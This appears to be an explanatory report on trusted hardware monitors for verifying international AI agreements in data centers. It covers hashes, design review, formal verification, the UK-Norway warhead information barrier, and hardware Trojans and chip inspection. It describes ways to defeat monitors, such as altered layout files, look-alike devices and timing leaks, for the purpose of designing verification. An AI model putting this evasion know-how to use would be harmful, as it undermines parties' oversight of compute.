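# Trusted monitors for AI data centers: what design review, installation, updates and maintenance can establish

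## Why a monitor in someone else's data center must satisfy two sides

A compute monitor is a device that records evidence about how a data center uses its AI chips. Governments could want such devices if they ever agree to limit AI development, for example by capping the computation used to train one model or by requiring certain safety tests before a company releases a model widely. Each government would then want to know whether the others were complying. But the chips sit in large buildings, often thousands to a building, and the party under inspection, called the host ("Prover" in many papers), owns the building, employs the staff and controls access. The verifier is the party that checks on the host, and could be a rival state or an international inspectorate.

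A monitor in a host's data center is useful only if both the verifier and the host accept it. The verifier has to believe the monitor's reports, even though the host's engineers work around the device for years. A rival may have helped make the device, yet the host has to believe that it does not leak models or code and cannot disrupt the machines. Arms-control specialists faced the same problem decades ago with instruments that measure nuclear warheads, and much of the vocabulary comes from their work.

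### What the monitors measure

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) surveys the possible instruments, drawing on earlier papers and 18 interviews with experts. It covers only large-scale work, meaning thousands of AI chips running for months. At that scale, a verifier that has been told of a data center wants to know whether the host declared its work there accurately (that a given model came from the stated code and data) and whether anything else ran there.

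A network tap is a monitor that reads the data passing along a cable and logs a random sample of it. It can sit between racks, between servers or, in the most ambitious versions, between individual AI chips. The verifier compares the sample with the host's declaration. If the host declared that a group of servers spent the week answering users' questions, but the log contains the kind of traffic that training produces, the declaration is wrong.

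Analog sensors measure physical quantities such as power draw, temperature or electromagnetic emissions, but they cannot identify a model. They help with what Baker and colleagues call compute accounting, in which the verifier adds up all the work the chips did and checks whether the declared work explains nearly all of it. If the declared work should draw 8 megawatts but the chips draw 10, a fifth of the power is unexplained. The verifier would also look for declared jobs that ran unusually slowly, or for chips whose physical signature does not fit the job. These checks do not settle whether the declared work was described honestly, so the verifier would also re-run random segments of it on computers that it trusts and check that the results roughly match.

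Cameras watch the hardware so that nobody can remove AI chips or open the other monitors unseen. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, already uses cameras in a similar way, and most data centers have security cameras. Baker and colleagues treat cameras only as a supplement, along with other measures they consider too narrow or too easy to get around for a verification regime to rely on alone.

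None of these kinds of monitor can find a data center that the host has hidden. To find one, a verifier would need other means, such as chip tracking from the factory onward, whistleblowers, or its own intelligence services.

### Why a separate device, when the chips have security features of their own

AI chips can already do some of this themselves. Many have secure boot, which lets a processor start only with approved software, and some can produce an attestation, a signed statement of which software the chip loaded. In principle, a chip could also sign a certificate for each job, recording which code and data produced a given model. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that on-chip features offer the most direct view of a computation, because external devices have to infer the computation from its traces.

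They doubt whether those features would hold against a state that wanted to defeat them. The record is mixed at best. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke Intel's Trusted Platform Module, a security component with a high certification. For 2024, Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in the equivalent protections of its own chips and AMD's. Some products have improved. For example, publicly known methods of breaking into an up-to-date iPhone have become rare. But the AI chip makers seldom invite outside laboratories to attack their products, and leading AI chips lack a region dedicated solely to security.

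Other problems would remain even with better habits. A feature that makes an AI chip safer may also make it slower or delay its release, and one hardware security expert told Baker and colleagues that it is "very difficult" to persuade manufacturers to give up performance. The verifier may not trust the company that designed the chip or the factory that made it, and between the United States and China such distrust is close to certain. Engineers also usually cannot repair a flaw in the silicon after manufacture. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million chips, about what Nvidia shipped to data centers in 2023, would cost $120 billion at $30,000 each.

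All of this follows from using one chip both to do the work and to attest to it. A separate monitor can be slow and simple, because it doesn't have to train a model, and the verifier can help decide where it comes from. Installers can add it to chips already in place, and if somebody finds a flaw in it, the parties can discard the monitor and keep the chips.

This case has weaknesses. Dedicated security devices have failed too, including the component the student broke. A tap that catches all traffic between individual chips would require changes to proprietary hardware that manufacturers package with the chips, while a tap further out would capture less. If the chips encrypt their traffic, a tap records unreadable data unless the host hands over the key. One monitor per AI chip would mean millions of monitors, though one per rack might be enough for a verifier who can accept a larger margin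 of error. There will be some error either way, and Baker and colleagues think external monitors suit agreements under which a small undeclared share of computing does not matter much. They expect the approach to fit the early years of an agreement best, because that share becomes more dangerous as developers learn to get the same capability from less computation. In 2025 they wrote that many of these technologies did not yet exist or had not faced serious attack, though prototypes of some now exist.

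Still, the two parties can work together on the difficulties of an external monitor, whereas the manufacturer controls the security of an AI chip.

### Authentication and certification

Arms control uses "authentication" for what the monitoring party needs from an instrument and "certification" for what the host needs. MacArthur, Hauck and Thron (2012) wrote *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems* at Los Alamos, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, about instruments that inspectors use on another country's warheads. They define authentication as the process by which the monitoring party gains "appropriate confidence" that what a monitoring system reports "accurately reflects the true state of the monitored item." They take their general definition of certification from information security, where it means a thorough assessment of whether a system's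 security controls are in place, work as intended and meet the requirements. In a treaty, they add, certification comes down to the host's concern that an inspection should release no sensitive information about the item or the facility. The host also wants its facility to keep working undisturbed.

So the verifier is responsible for authentication and the host for certification. (In computing, "authentication" more often means checking who someone is, for instance with a password.) *Authentication in Arms Control* (Tolk, 2015) divides authentication into two requirements. The equipment must report accurately, and the data the verifier reads must come from that equipment, date from the right period and be unaltered. The second requirement is needed because even if a tap records accurately, someone could replace its records before the verifier gets them.

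The host and the verifier mostly want the same things from a monitor's design. MacArthur and colleagues list fourteen design principles, and ten serve both sides, including simplicity, minimal functions, parts that inspectors can examine completely, and documentation good enough for a stranger to build a copy. The other four matter mainly to one side. The host needs a device that fails without revealing secrets and holds none when the power is off. The verifier needs tamper-indicating features and protection against unauthorized access, which the host needs less because it already controls who enters its own building. Each side also refuses "black boxes", which are parts supplied by the other side that it cannot fully understand.

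The two sides' needs conflict over both information and access. An instrument that measures a warhead sits behind an information barrier, a set of hardware, software and procedures that releases only an agreed answer, such as whether the quantity of some material is above a threshold. MacArthur and colleagues remark that the barrier also "protects" the inspectors from the evidence they would need to confirm the declaration. As the barrier hides more of the measurement, the inspectors have to take more about the instrument on faith.

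The host and the inspectors each want to be the last to examine the device in private. The host could use that time to swap a part and control what the inspectors read, and the inspectors could use it to add a part that records the host's secrets. Any access that lets one party check the device thoroughly, such as opening it, loading test software or taking it away for a week, also lets that party change it. Good intentions do not solve this problem, because the other side cannot verify them.

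MacArthur and colleagues propose a way around this. The parties develop the instrument together, and the host certifies several copies. The inspectors then choose at random which copy to use and which to take home and dismantle. The copy in use is therefore one the host has certified, and a host that had doctored some copies would not know beforehand which of them the inspectors would dismantle. The procedure is good, but MacArthur and colleagues had in mind one instrument and one visit. A tap in a data center stays in place for years, so no examination of it is final. They also set aside the case of a party that is not committed to the agreement, which is the case a rival state would worry about.

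The host demands total confidence that nothing leaks, while the inspectors settle for "appropriate" confidence that the reports are true. Two things offset this imbalance. Either party can veto a design, and the parties take turns as host and inspector, so a host that abuses its position can expect the same treatment in return. Neither solves the problem. US working groups took up the question in 1999 and 2000, and *An Architectural Approach to Authentication and Certification of Arms Control Equipment*, which reviews some thirty years of such work, describes satisfying both parties at once as a continuing challenge.

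### Monitoring that serves one side

Most monitoring today is not designed to satisfy both sides. On November 30, 2026, NVIDIA announced that it would require non-US "neoclouds", companies that rent out computing on its chips, to use a tool called Fleet Intelligence. Customers use it to verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department office that runs export controls. The aim is to catch smuggling. The tool already covers more than 100,000 data center chips, and NVIDIA will also keep checking customers' sites after delivery. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*, reported that the announcement came a day before NVIDIA's chief executive was due in Congress, where members wanted answers about advanced chips that had reportedly reached China.

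NVIDIA first presented the tool as an optional service that let operators monitor the health of their own chips. Software on each machine sends operating data to a cloud service that NVIDIA hosts, according to Converge Digest's *NVIDIA Previews GPU Fleet Monitoring Service for AI Data Centers*. The company stressed then that the service only read data and contained no tracking hardware, kill switches or backdoors. It later published the source code of the program that runs on customers' machines so that customers could audit it, as Converge Digest's *NVIDIA’s New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* (2026) reported. NVIDIA says the service checks, among other things, how busy the chips are, whether parts are failing, and whether the firmware (the low-level software inside the hardware) is intact.

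A customer who can read the source code has part of what arms controllers call certification, but the rest of the arrangement is one-sided. Nvidia designs the tool, runs the service that collects the data and sells the chips. One government controls the audits, and nobody abroad can check American data centers in return. The neoclouds had no veto over the new purpose when a service that Nvidia had offered for maintenance became a condition of doing business.

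Nvidia's program would also work poorly against a determined state, which it wasn't built to counter. It runs on the operator's own machines, next to the chips it reports on, so it has the same problems as on-chip monitoring. A chip's location and how hard it is working are also weak evidence of which model it is training. A treaty monitor would have to do more, serve a verifier with less reason to trust the machine, and get the consent of a host that could refuse.

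### Where the United States and China stand

No such treaty exists. During Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States in September 2026, the two governments agreed to set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November, and to open a communication channel for AI incidents, as Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported. The White House calls it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). On November 11, the Russian state outlet Sputnik quoted US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that the dialogue had begun (*US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026). Both governments' texts describe exchanging views, and neither description of the dialogue includes verification (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*).

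Researchers have gone further than the governments. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), written by a group with both Chinese and Western members, examines how the two countries could turn shared aims into claims that each could check. The group judges that the available mechanisms differ in maturity, and that practical arrangements acceptable to both sides will require more research, testing, and talks with the authorities and industry. Anyone designing a monitor today therefore has to guess what both sides would accept, because nobody has written the terms of an agreement.

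### Hashes

Monitors can be useful while revealing little, largely because of a cryptographic tool called a hash. A hash is a short string of characters that a fixed, public recipe computes from data of any length. One common recipe, SHA-256, always gives 64 characters. The same data always give the same hash, but a small change to the data gives one that looks unrelated. The SHA-256 hash of "abc" begins ba7816bf, for example, while that of "ABC" begins b5d4045c. With a sound recipe, it is practically impossible to find different data with the same hash, or to work out the original data from a hash unless one could have guessed them.

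In a data center, a tap reads a stretch of traffic, computes its hash and keeps only the hash, so the verifier can take the hashes home without taking any of the host's code. The host has to store the traffic for an agreed time. Months later, the verifier can pick that stretch for inspection. The host then loads the stored data onto a computer that both sides accept, which hashes it again. The two hashes match if the data is exactly what the tap read and differ if the host has altered or lost any of it.

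A hash does not hide data that someone can guess. If a message can only be "yes" or "no", anyone can hash both words and see which one matches, so designers mix in a secret random number first. A hash of encrypted traffic commits the host to the encrypted version, and the verifier still needs the key to read it. Most importantly for what follows, a matching hash ties the host's data only to whatever the tap hashed. The hashes will still match if the tap hashed invented traffic or missed half the cables.

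Hashes also identify software. If each side computes the hash of its copy of a program and the hashes match, both have the same program, and neither has to send the other a copy to prove it.

### A data center with 1,000 taps

Suppose a host runs 1,000 servers, each with eight AI chips and a tap on its network link. The taps all have the same design. Each copies a random sample of the traffic entering and leaving its server, hashes it and reports the hashes at agreed times. Traffic among the eight chips inside a server never reaches the tap, and the parties' agreement accounts for this. The verifier and the host do not trust each other. The host lets the verifier's inspectors in a few times a year, under escort. For the rest of the year, the host's staff have unsupervised access to the taps.

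This arrangement works only if six claims are true. The table lists each claim and what each side fears if it is false.

| Claim | The verifier's fear | The host's fear |
|---|---|---|
| Design: the agreed design does what the parties agreed and nothing else | A flaw lets certain traffic pass without a record, and the host knows which | A hidden function copies model weights or can shut servers down |
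| Match: each of the 1,000 units matches the design | The host has swapped in look-alikes that report whatever it likes | A few units contain an extra chip or a radio |
| Placement: each tap sits where it sees everything it should | A second cable runs around the tap, or some servers have no tap | A tap sits on a link that the agreement left out |
| Software: each tap runs the approved program | A changed program drops awkward records | A changed program records too much, or an update stops all the taps at once and the servers with them |
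| Communication: the taps send and keep only what the parties agreed | The taps let the host know which traffic they are about to sample | The taps hide secrets in the timing of permitted messages, or a discarded tap leaves the building with data in its memory |
| Continuity: all of this has stayed true since the last check | Someone opened a tap the night after the inspectors left | The inspector who came to repair a tap left something behind |

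Evidence for one of these is easily mistaken for evidence for another. A seal that has stayed unbroken for a year is evidence of continuity, but it doesn't show that the tap was genuine when it was sealed. Similarly, the approved program can run correctly on a tap that the traffic no longer passes through. A tap's processor can report the hash of its own software, but the report is useful only if the processor is the one in the design. A check on the software therefore depends on the tap matching the design, and so on the design itself.

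The same failure can also harm the two sides to very different degrees. The verifier may well be able to tolerate the host corrupting a single tap, because it loses sight of only one server in a thousand. But a single tap corrupted by the verifier may be enough to steal a model, because the model's weights pass the tap when a server loads them over the network. This is probably the best reason for the imbalance that MacArthur and colleagues noticed, in which hosts demand total confidence and inspectors make do with less. For the same reason, checking a random sample of taps may not satisfy a host, even though it can show a verifier that most of them are sound.

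A fault in the design is the exception because all 1,000 taps share it. A host that knows of a blind spot can use it on every server, and a verifier that hid a function in the design has it in every tap.

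## Reviewing the hardware design

All 1,000 taps in the example share one design, so the two sides can examine it once, before anyone builds a tap. In a design review, engineers check a device's plans for faults and hidden functions. A tap's plans include a parts list and drawings of its circuit board. If the tap has its own chip, the reviewers also examine the chip's design. The chip's designers first describe what the circuit should do in a hardware description language, which looks much like a computer program. Software turns this description into a netlist, a list of every logic gate and connection, and then into a layout, the pattern of shapes that the factory prints on the silicon.

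### Forms of review

At a minimum, the party that designed the tap discloses the plans to the other side. It may attach conditions, such as a closed room and a fixed number of days, which limit what the reviewers can find. Open publication removes these conditions and allows people with no stake in the agreement to review the design. It also rules out designs that are safe only while nobody knows how they work. In *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs*, Bellemare (2024) requires open publication for any chip that strangers are supposed to trust, following an old rule in cryptography that a system should remain secure even if an adversary obtains its plans.

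In joint development, the two sides write the specification and choose the parts together. A reviewer who attends the design meetings learns why each part is included, which finished plans may not show, and can object to a part before anything else depends on it.

Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a circuit meets its specification for every possible input, which testing cannot show. Suppose a hidden function is triggered only by one particular 128-bit pattern. A tester trying a billion patterns a second would need about ten billion trillion years to try all 2^128. A proof covers every pattern because it is derived from the circuit's logic, not from running the circuit.

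Hostile testing, or red teaming, means paying skilled attackers to break a working device. Besides studying the plans, they can overheat the device, disturb its power supply or measure what it emits. A tap that sits for years in the host's building has to withstand all of these attacks.

Outside attackers are also useful because the host and the verifier are rivals, and a reviewer on either side who finds a flaw may not want it fixed. If the host's engineers notice that the tap misses a certain kind of traffic, the host gains by keeping quiet, and the verifier has the same temptation if its engineers notice a leak. Each side can therefore rely on its own reviewers to report the flaws it fears, but not on the other side's. Outsiders paid for reporting flaws have less reason to stay silent, if the reward is large enough. Baker and colleagues report that companies rarely offer more than $100,000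 even for the most serious hardware flaws. A state might well pay more for a flaw that only it knew about.

### What a clean review has to assume

Suppose the reviewers finish and report nothing wrong. It follows that the design does what the parties agreed, and nothing else, only if four premises hold:

- The disclosed design is complete.
- The reviewers can understand it.
- They would have found a hidden function if there were one.
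- The specification forbids the harms that the parties fear.

Completeness is hard to establish because chip designers usually buy some blocks of circuitry from other companies. Bellemare points out that the designer of a block can insert a secret function that departs from the block's declared specification. Baker and colleagues also warn that an open security module might be a decoy that is on the chip but controls nothing.

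A party could also show reviewers an honest description of a chip and send the factory a layout with additions. Reviewers can run the design software themselves and compare the layouts, but the software does not always produce the same layout twice, and a run for a leading modern chip can occupy 20,000 to 100,000 processor cores. Baker and colleagues list matching a chip's layout to its description as an open research problem. A tap's chip would be far smaller, which should make the check easier.

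An interviewee with manufacturing experience told Baker and colleagues in 2024 that many people inside a chip company would normally learn of a change to an existing chip's design, because software enforces the approval process and several layers of management sign off. That protects against a rogue employee, but it is less reassuring when the company's own government orders the change.

The problem gets worse as the monitor moves closer to the AI chip. In *Part II* of a three-part study of monitoring hardware, Petrie and Aarne (2025) proposed a "guarantee processor" that checks how an AI chip is used. They found that building it deep into the chip would make it harder for attackers to disable but also harder for outsiders to audit. As a compromise, they suggested a dedicated block whose plans the chip maker could publish while keeping the rest of the chip's design secret. A tap in its own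 box allows more disclosure, since the parties can publish everything in the box that they designed.

### Why simplicity matters more than openness

Publishing a design lets people read it, but it may still be too large for anyone to check in full. Programmers have scrutinized Linux, the open-source operating system, for decades, yet it has millions of lines of code, and Baker and colleagues cite more than 1,000 security vulnerabilities found in it in recent years alone. They contrast it with the smallest open-source hypervisors, programs that keep several operating systems apart on one machine, which have tens of thousands of lines. One security expert told them that such a hypervisor would suit even high-stakes uses after extensive auditing.

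A minimal tap has to copy traffic, pick a random sample, hash it, and store and send the hashes. A separate fixed circuit can do each of these jobs. For instance, the SHA-256 hash function processes data in 64-byte blocks and takes 64 steps per block. A circuit that performs one step per clock tick therefore handles one byte per tick, or 1 gigabyte a second at a billion ticks per second. Baker and colleagues put the traffic between servers at around 100 gigabytes a second, so one circuit could keep up with a 1 percent sample. A hundred copies could hash everything, and reviewers would still need to understand only one hashing circuit.

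A general-purpose processor could do the same jobs in software, but it would be harder to review. It would contain many more parts and, more importantly, its behavior would depend on its program. A processor that copies model weights to an output is working as specified, because copying data is an ordinary operation. To rule out such copying, reviewers would have to examine every program the processor will ever run, as well as the processor itself. With a fixed circuit, they can start at the wire that leaves the tap and trace back everything that can affect it.

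Simpler hardware can be harder to adapt. Petrie and Aarne want general-purpose logic in their monitor so that the parties can change the rules as AI changes. If the parties to a treaty with fixed taps agreed on a new kind of check, they might have to replace all the taps. A fast link also limits how simple a tap can be. Whatever happens to the data later, something has to receive it at full speed, and commercial parts that do this are themselves complicated.

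Designers can contain complexity that they can't avoid. *Improving Trust in Information Barriers through Separate Provisioning of Hardware and Firmware* describes an instrument for measuring warheads that is split into two halves, an idea more than 20 years old. One half handles the secret measurement on hardware that the host supplies, and passes only the non-secret result to the other half, which communicates with the user. A host reviewing such a device can concentrate on the narrow connection between the halves.

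### Would reviewers find a hidden function?

Security chips have a discouraging record. A student broke an Intel component that professional evaluators had approved. A hardware security expert told Baker and colleagues in 2024 that researchers had broken the guarantees of every hardware security module (a component dedicated to security tasks) they got hold of. Researchers have found many vulnerabilities in SGX, Intel's 2015 technology for shielding a computation from the rest of the machine. Companies including Apple, SpaceX and NVIDIA have sold products with flawed secure boot.

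A monitor must withstand physical attacks, because the host has physical access to a tap all year. Many of the protections sold for servers do not attempt this, and Bellemare notes that the commercial versions exclude attacks by someone with physical access to the chip. The protections available in 2026 were not much better. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), an account of a May meeting of over 100 researchers and engineers on verifying AI development, describes them as typically weak against sophisticated physical attacks.

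This is limited evidence about a tap. The expert's remark is one person's recollection, and researchers are more likely to publish when they break a chip than when they fail. Most of the products were more complicated than a minimal tap. The flaws were also mostly mistakes that let an attacker in, so they are only indirect evidence about deliberately planted functions. Still, if certified evaluators miss errors that nobody tried to hide, they will probably do worse against an intelligence service that disguises a backdoor as an error.

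The same record supports hostile testing, since attackers found many of these flaws once they had the device and a reason to try. Open designs seem to attract more of this testing. One interviewee told Baker and colleagues about a laboratory that does "90%" of its attack work on open-source hardware, because such hardware is easier to study and its designers are more willing to make changes. Intel, whose products are closed, counted 21 hardware vulnerabilities in 2024 that its own staff had found and none that outsiders had found. Its staff may be very good at finding flaws, or few outsiders may have been looking.

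AI may help reviewers find more flaws. According to the workshop account, Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from public release in early 2026 and reported that the model had found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system. A hardware description is also code, so models may become able to review it too. Both parties could then review a tap more thoroughly than any human team could, but a party that wanted to find a flaw and keep it secret could also do so more easily.

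### What a proof covers

The parties could start from existing open designs. OpenTitan is an open-source root of trust, a small security component that a larger system relies on to check its software at startup. Caliptra, which AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA started, is an open root of trust for building into data center processors. A network tap could use parts of either, though neither is a tap itself.

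Engineers have formally verified a processor of roughly the kind a trusted monitor would need. CHERIoT-Ibex is a small open-source core with built-in protections against memory errors, a common source of security flaws. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers lead significant advance in processor verification for CHERIoT-Ibex* describes how Tom Melham and the undergraduate Louis-Emile Ploix worked on it with the University of Cambridge, Microsoft and lowRISC, a nonprofit that develops open chips. The team started from the official specification, which defines precisely what each instruction should do in a language called Sail. Software converted the specification into a reference model in the same kind of language as the chip design. The team then proved that the design and the model behave identically, however long the processor runs. lowRISC published the verification framework alongside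 the design and has applied it to the ordinary Ibex core, which OpenTitan uses.

This work grew out of a third-year undergraduate project, so proofs on this scale are well within a treaty's budget. A rival state would still have to trust the commercial tool the team used, which comes from the American company Cadence, or redo the proof with another. The proof also covers only the core, while a finished chip has memory, input and output circuits, and perhaps encryption hardware. The specification defines the results of instructions but not their timing or power use, and a device can leak information through either. Most importantly, CHERIoT-Ibex is a general-purpose core, and the proof guarantees that it will run any program correctly, including a harmful one, within the limits its memory protections impose.

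For a tap, most of the difficulty is in writing the specification. A circuit could satisfy "the tap reports hashes of sampled traffic" and still skip any traffic that carries a secret mark. The verifier needs a stronger statement, such as that the contents of the traffic do not affect which pieces the tap selects. The host might ask that nothing about the traffic affect the output except through the agreed hashes. If that statement covers what the tap's messages contain but not when the tap sends them, a circuit proven to meet it could still hide information in the timing.

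Baker and colleagues called formal verification labor-intensive in 2025 and expected AI to reduce the labor. At the May 2026 workshop, Adam Chlipala of MIT discussed how making proofs easier to produce could eliminate many hardware and software vulnerabilities. Easier proofs would help reviewers understand and search the design, which they now do by hand. But the parties would still have to think of every harm that the specification should forbid.

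### The UK-Norway information barrier

The best-documented attempt at joint development comes from nuclear disarmament. In 2007, British and Norwegian laboratories began building an information barrier together, for inspecting warhead components inside closed containers. It was the first time a nuclear-armed state had worked with a state without nuclear weapons on this kind of research. The UK-Norway Initiative's *Presentation on the UK–Norway Initiative on Nuclear Warhead Dismantlement Verification* (2009) lists their starting assumptions: each side would trust only a jointly developed device, complex equipment would be hard to authenticate, and even a successful authentication would be difficult to prove to decision makers without technical training. The laboratories decided to keep the device as simple as possible.

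Norway and the United Kingdom (2010) described the first version. A detector picks up gamma radiation from the container, and an electronic unit checks whether the energies match the declared material. A green light means they match, and a red light means the material is absent or there is too little of it. The unit then deletes the measurements. Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment built one prototype from the joint design, and two Norwegian institutes built another. The teams measured cobalt-60 instead of plutonium to avoid passing on weapons knowledge. Both prototypes went through an agreed test program and then worked in a June 2009 exercise, in which Norway played a nuclear-armed host and British inspectors followed the dismantling of a mock bomb.

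The electronic unit was easy to inspect because it consisted of standard commercial parts in separate modules. Before a measurement, the inspectors could ask the host to swap any module for another and then examine the removed one thoroughly. After a measurement, they could examine every module except the one that had processed the data. The project also produced two versions of the analysis software to learn which was easier to authenticate. One was in the high-level language Ada and the other was in assembly code, which is much closer to the instructions that the processor runs.

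A later version measured real plutonium and checked whether the ratio of two of its isotopes was above the threshold for "weapons grade". The team tested it in autumn 2012 at Dounreay, a nuclear site in Scotland, on samples of several hundred grams (Norway and the United Kingdom, *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative*, 2015). They then improved its accuracy and in 2014 tried it on internationally recognized standard samples to estimate how often it would give a wrong answer in a laboratory.

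After eight years of cooperation between two friendly governments, the participants still called the device a research tool. They had shown that it worked in the laboratory but did not yet know how to interpret a green light from an unknown object in a working weapons facility. They found that authenticating equipment to both sides' satisfaction and then keeping custody of it was elaborate and slow. They also concluded that nobody could settle the specification in isolation, because the risks a review should look for change as the parties work out their inspection procedures. They recommended that future partners agree in writing on the data, the analysis, and every aspect of the hardware and software.

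Outsiders were no more optimistic. In December 2011, delegates from twelve states without nuclear weapons met the team in London, with American experts attending. According to the workshop report, the UK-Norway Initiative's *The UK*, they widely accepted that "jointly trustable systems" still required major technological development. Some said that a real inspection might be more hostile than the project's scenarios. Reistad's *Disarmament Verification* (2016) still described many approaches as unexplored.

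Although the unit was simple and the two countries designed it together, they bought its electronic components on the open market, so their joint design did not cover the inside of the chips. The same limit applies to taps. Publication brought some further scrutiny. Reistad, Syed and colleagues (2019), in *Investigating the method of UK*, analyzed the robustness of the published algorithm, and Syed, Husviet and colleagues, in *Testing And Verifying Information Barrier Methodology On Spent Fuel Assemblies*, tried it on used reactor fuel. But most of these researchers worked at Norwegian institutions that had taken part in the project, so outsiders had done little of the checking.

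In the 2009 exercise, the host supplied all the equipment that the inspectors used in the high-security area. For the game, the players assumed that both sides had authenticated it, but nobody actually had. A host that wanted to cheat could have brought a different box with the same two lights instead of looking for a flaw in the joint design. Design review leaves a tap open to the same substitution. Even if reviewers proved beyond doubt that the agreed design was sound, the device in the rack could be a look-alike.

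## Checking that the delivered devices match the design

A design review produces an approved set of files, but the verifier and the host need 1,000 physical taps that match those files. A tap might not match because a factory made it badly or because somebody altered it. Engineers call a hidden malicious change to a chip or circuit board a hardware Trojan. It can be as large as a radio soldered to the board or as small as one wrong logic gate among millions.

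The easiest check is to switch the tap on and compare its behavior with the specification. This finds manufacturing faults and any change that is always active, but it will usually miss a Trojan that waits for a rare trigger. To detect or prevent such a Trojan, the parties have to examine the hardware itself or control how it was made.

### How a tap can change after the review

Most companies that design chips don't own a factory. They send the layout file to a foundry, which manufactures chips for other companies. The foundry turns the file into masks, the plates through which light prints each layer onto the silicon. Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) point out in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* that an attacker could alter the file on its way to the foundry or on the foundry's own computers. One employee with access to the files would be enough. Everyone else would then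 manufacture the chip without knowing it had been altered.

More people handle the chip after that. Flashbots' *ZTEE2 Supply Chains* reports that as many as 10 parties may gain access to a security chip during production. Once a chip leaves the foundry for packaging and distribution, attackers can also work on it physically, according to *Nanoelectromechanical Systems (NEMS) for Hardware Security in Advanced Packaging* (2026). For example, they can use a focused ion beam to cut and redraw individual wires.

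Even a careful buyer can lose track of its parts. The same paper cites a 2012 US Senate investigation that found over 1,800 cases of suspected counterfeit electronics in military systems, including the mission computers of fighter jets. Counterfeiters mostly want money rather than secrets, but an intelligence service could use the same routes.

### Watching the factory

The two sides could send observers to the foundry. When the layout file arrives, both sides can compute its hash to confirm that the foundry has the approved version. They can also count the wafers (the silicon discs on which the chips are printed) and make sure no extra ones leave the building.

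The hash soon stops being useful because the foundry adjusts the shapes in the file before making masks, to compensate for the way light blurs them, and the adjusted file has a different hash. Observers would also see little of the manufacturing, since a wafer spends months going through hundreds of steps inside closed machines. Even an attentive observer would not notice the file alteration that Dorschel and colleagues describe, because it requires no unusual step on the factory floor.

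The observers would learn more from measurements taken during production. *ML-enabled assured microelectronics manufacturing* (Jacob, Damoulakis and colleagues, 2021) describes a patented method that builds one three-dimensional image of the chip from the design files and another from production-line measurements, then compares them. It is meant to catch a swapped or added mask before the chip leaves the factory. But the measurements come from the factory's own instruments, so a party that distrusts the factory would first have to check the instruments.

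The main difficulty with observation is getting access. A foundry makes chips for many customers and has its own trade secrets, so it may not want a rival government's engineers near its machines. Observers at one foundry can also check only the chips made there, and a tap needs memory, power regulators and network parts that usually come from other factories.

### A supply chain that one side trusts

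The verifier could instead build the taps at home from parts it trusts. This would settle most of its doubts about them without special access to a foreign factory. It would be the worst arrangement for the host, because a rival would have built every tap. If the host built the taps, the positions would be reversed.

A one-sided supply chain still simplifies the problem, since only one party then has to inspect the units. It matters a great deal which party that is. Because a verifier can tolerate a few bad units and a host cannot, inspection is easier when the host builds the taps and the verifier checks them. The drawback is that a host that wants to cheat gets to make every unit. (Some designs avoid the choice by giving each side its own device.)

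### Weighing, X-rays and infrared light

Some inspections leave the tap in working order, so the parties can perform them on every unit.

Weighing is the quickest check. A scale would reveal a hidden battery or a second circuit board, but not a small chip. A silicon chip 2 millimeters square and 0.2 millimeters thick weighs about 2 milligrams, which is two parts in a million of a 1-kilogram tap. The amount of solder could easily vary by more than that from one tap to another.

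An X-ray shows the inside of the box, including the outlines of the chips, the wires between them and any antenna. Inspectors can compare it in minutes with an X-ray of a reference unit. This is good protection against an added part, but not against a chip replaced with another of the same size and shape, because an ordinary X-ray machine cannot resolve the circuits inside. According to Dorschel and colleagues, much finer X-ray images have so far required a synchrotron, a type of particle accelerator.

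Infrared light can reveal some of what ordinary X-rays miss. Silicon is opaque to visible light but lets through light with a wavelength of a little over 1,000 nanometers. *Infra-Red, In-Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon* (Huang, 2023) describes how to shine such light into the back of a chip and photograph the circuits with a slightly modified digital camera. This doesn't destroy the chip, and the equipment is cheap enough for a small workshop. The method works only if the package leaves the back of the silicon exposed, which the designers of a tap could require.

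Light of this wavelength blurs details much smaller than a micrometer (1,000 nanometers), so the image shows blocks of memory and logic but not individual transistors. Huang therefore proposes combining imaging with electronic self-tests. A thorough test shows that the logic gives the right answers, but extra circuitry could defeat it by detecting the test, supplying those answers, and doing something else the rest of the time. Such circuitry takes up space, and the image can show that there is no room for it. A change to a handful of gates would still be too small to see in the image, so the parties would have to rely on the tests to find it.

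### Taking chips apart

To see individual gates, inspectors have to destroy the chip. They grind or etch away material until the circuits are exposed, photograph the surface in small tiles with a scanning electron microscope, and stitch the tiles together. Software then compares each gate in the picture with the one at the same position in the layout file. The equipment is expensive and the work takes experts many hours, so inspecting every unit this way would be impractical even if the chips survived.

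Puschner and colleagues ran the best public test of the method in 2023, using four chips. According to All About Circuits, a red team made small changes to the layouts as stand-ins for Trojans, and a blue team looked for differences between the layouts and the manufactured chips. The chips came from four generations of manufacturing technology, labeled 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometers (smaller numbers mean newer technology and more tightly packed circuits). According to Dorschel and colleagues, the blue team missed changes only on the 28-nanometer chip.

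One possible reason was that the images of the smallest circuits were not sharp enough, and a better microscope would help. The other was that some gates look alike. To test these explanations, Dorschel and colleagues went back to the published images. Designers assemble a chip from a library of a few hundred ready-made gates. In these images, each gate appears as a pattern of bright dots, which are vertical metal connections. For every type of gate, the researchers aligned 50 examples and kept only the dots that most of them shared, which removed most of the noise. They then compared each pair of gates that had the same width but different functions.

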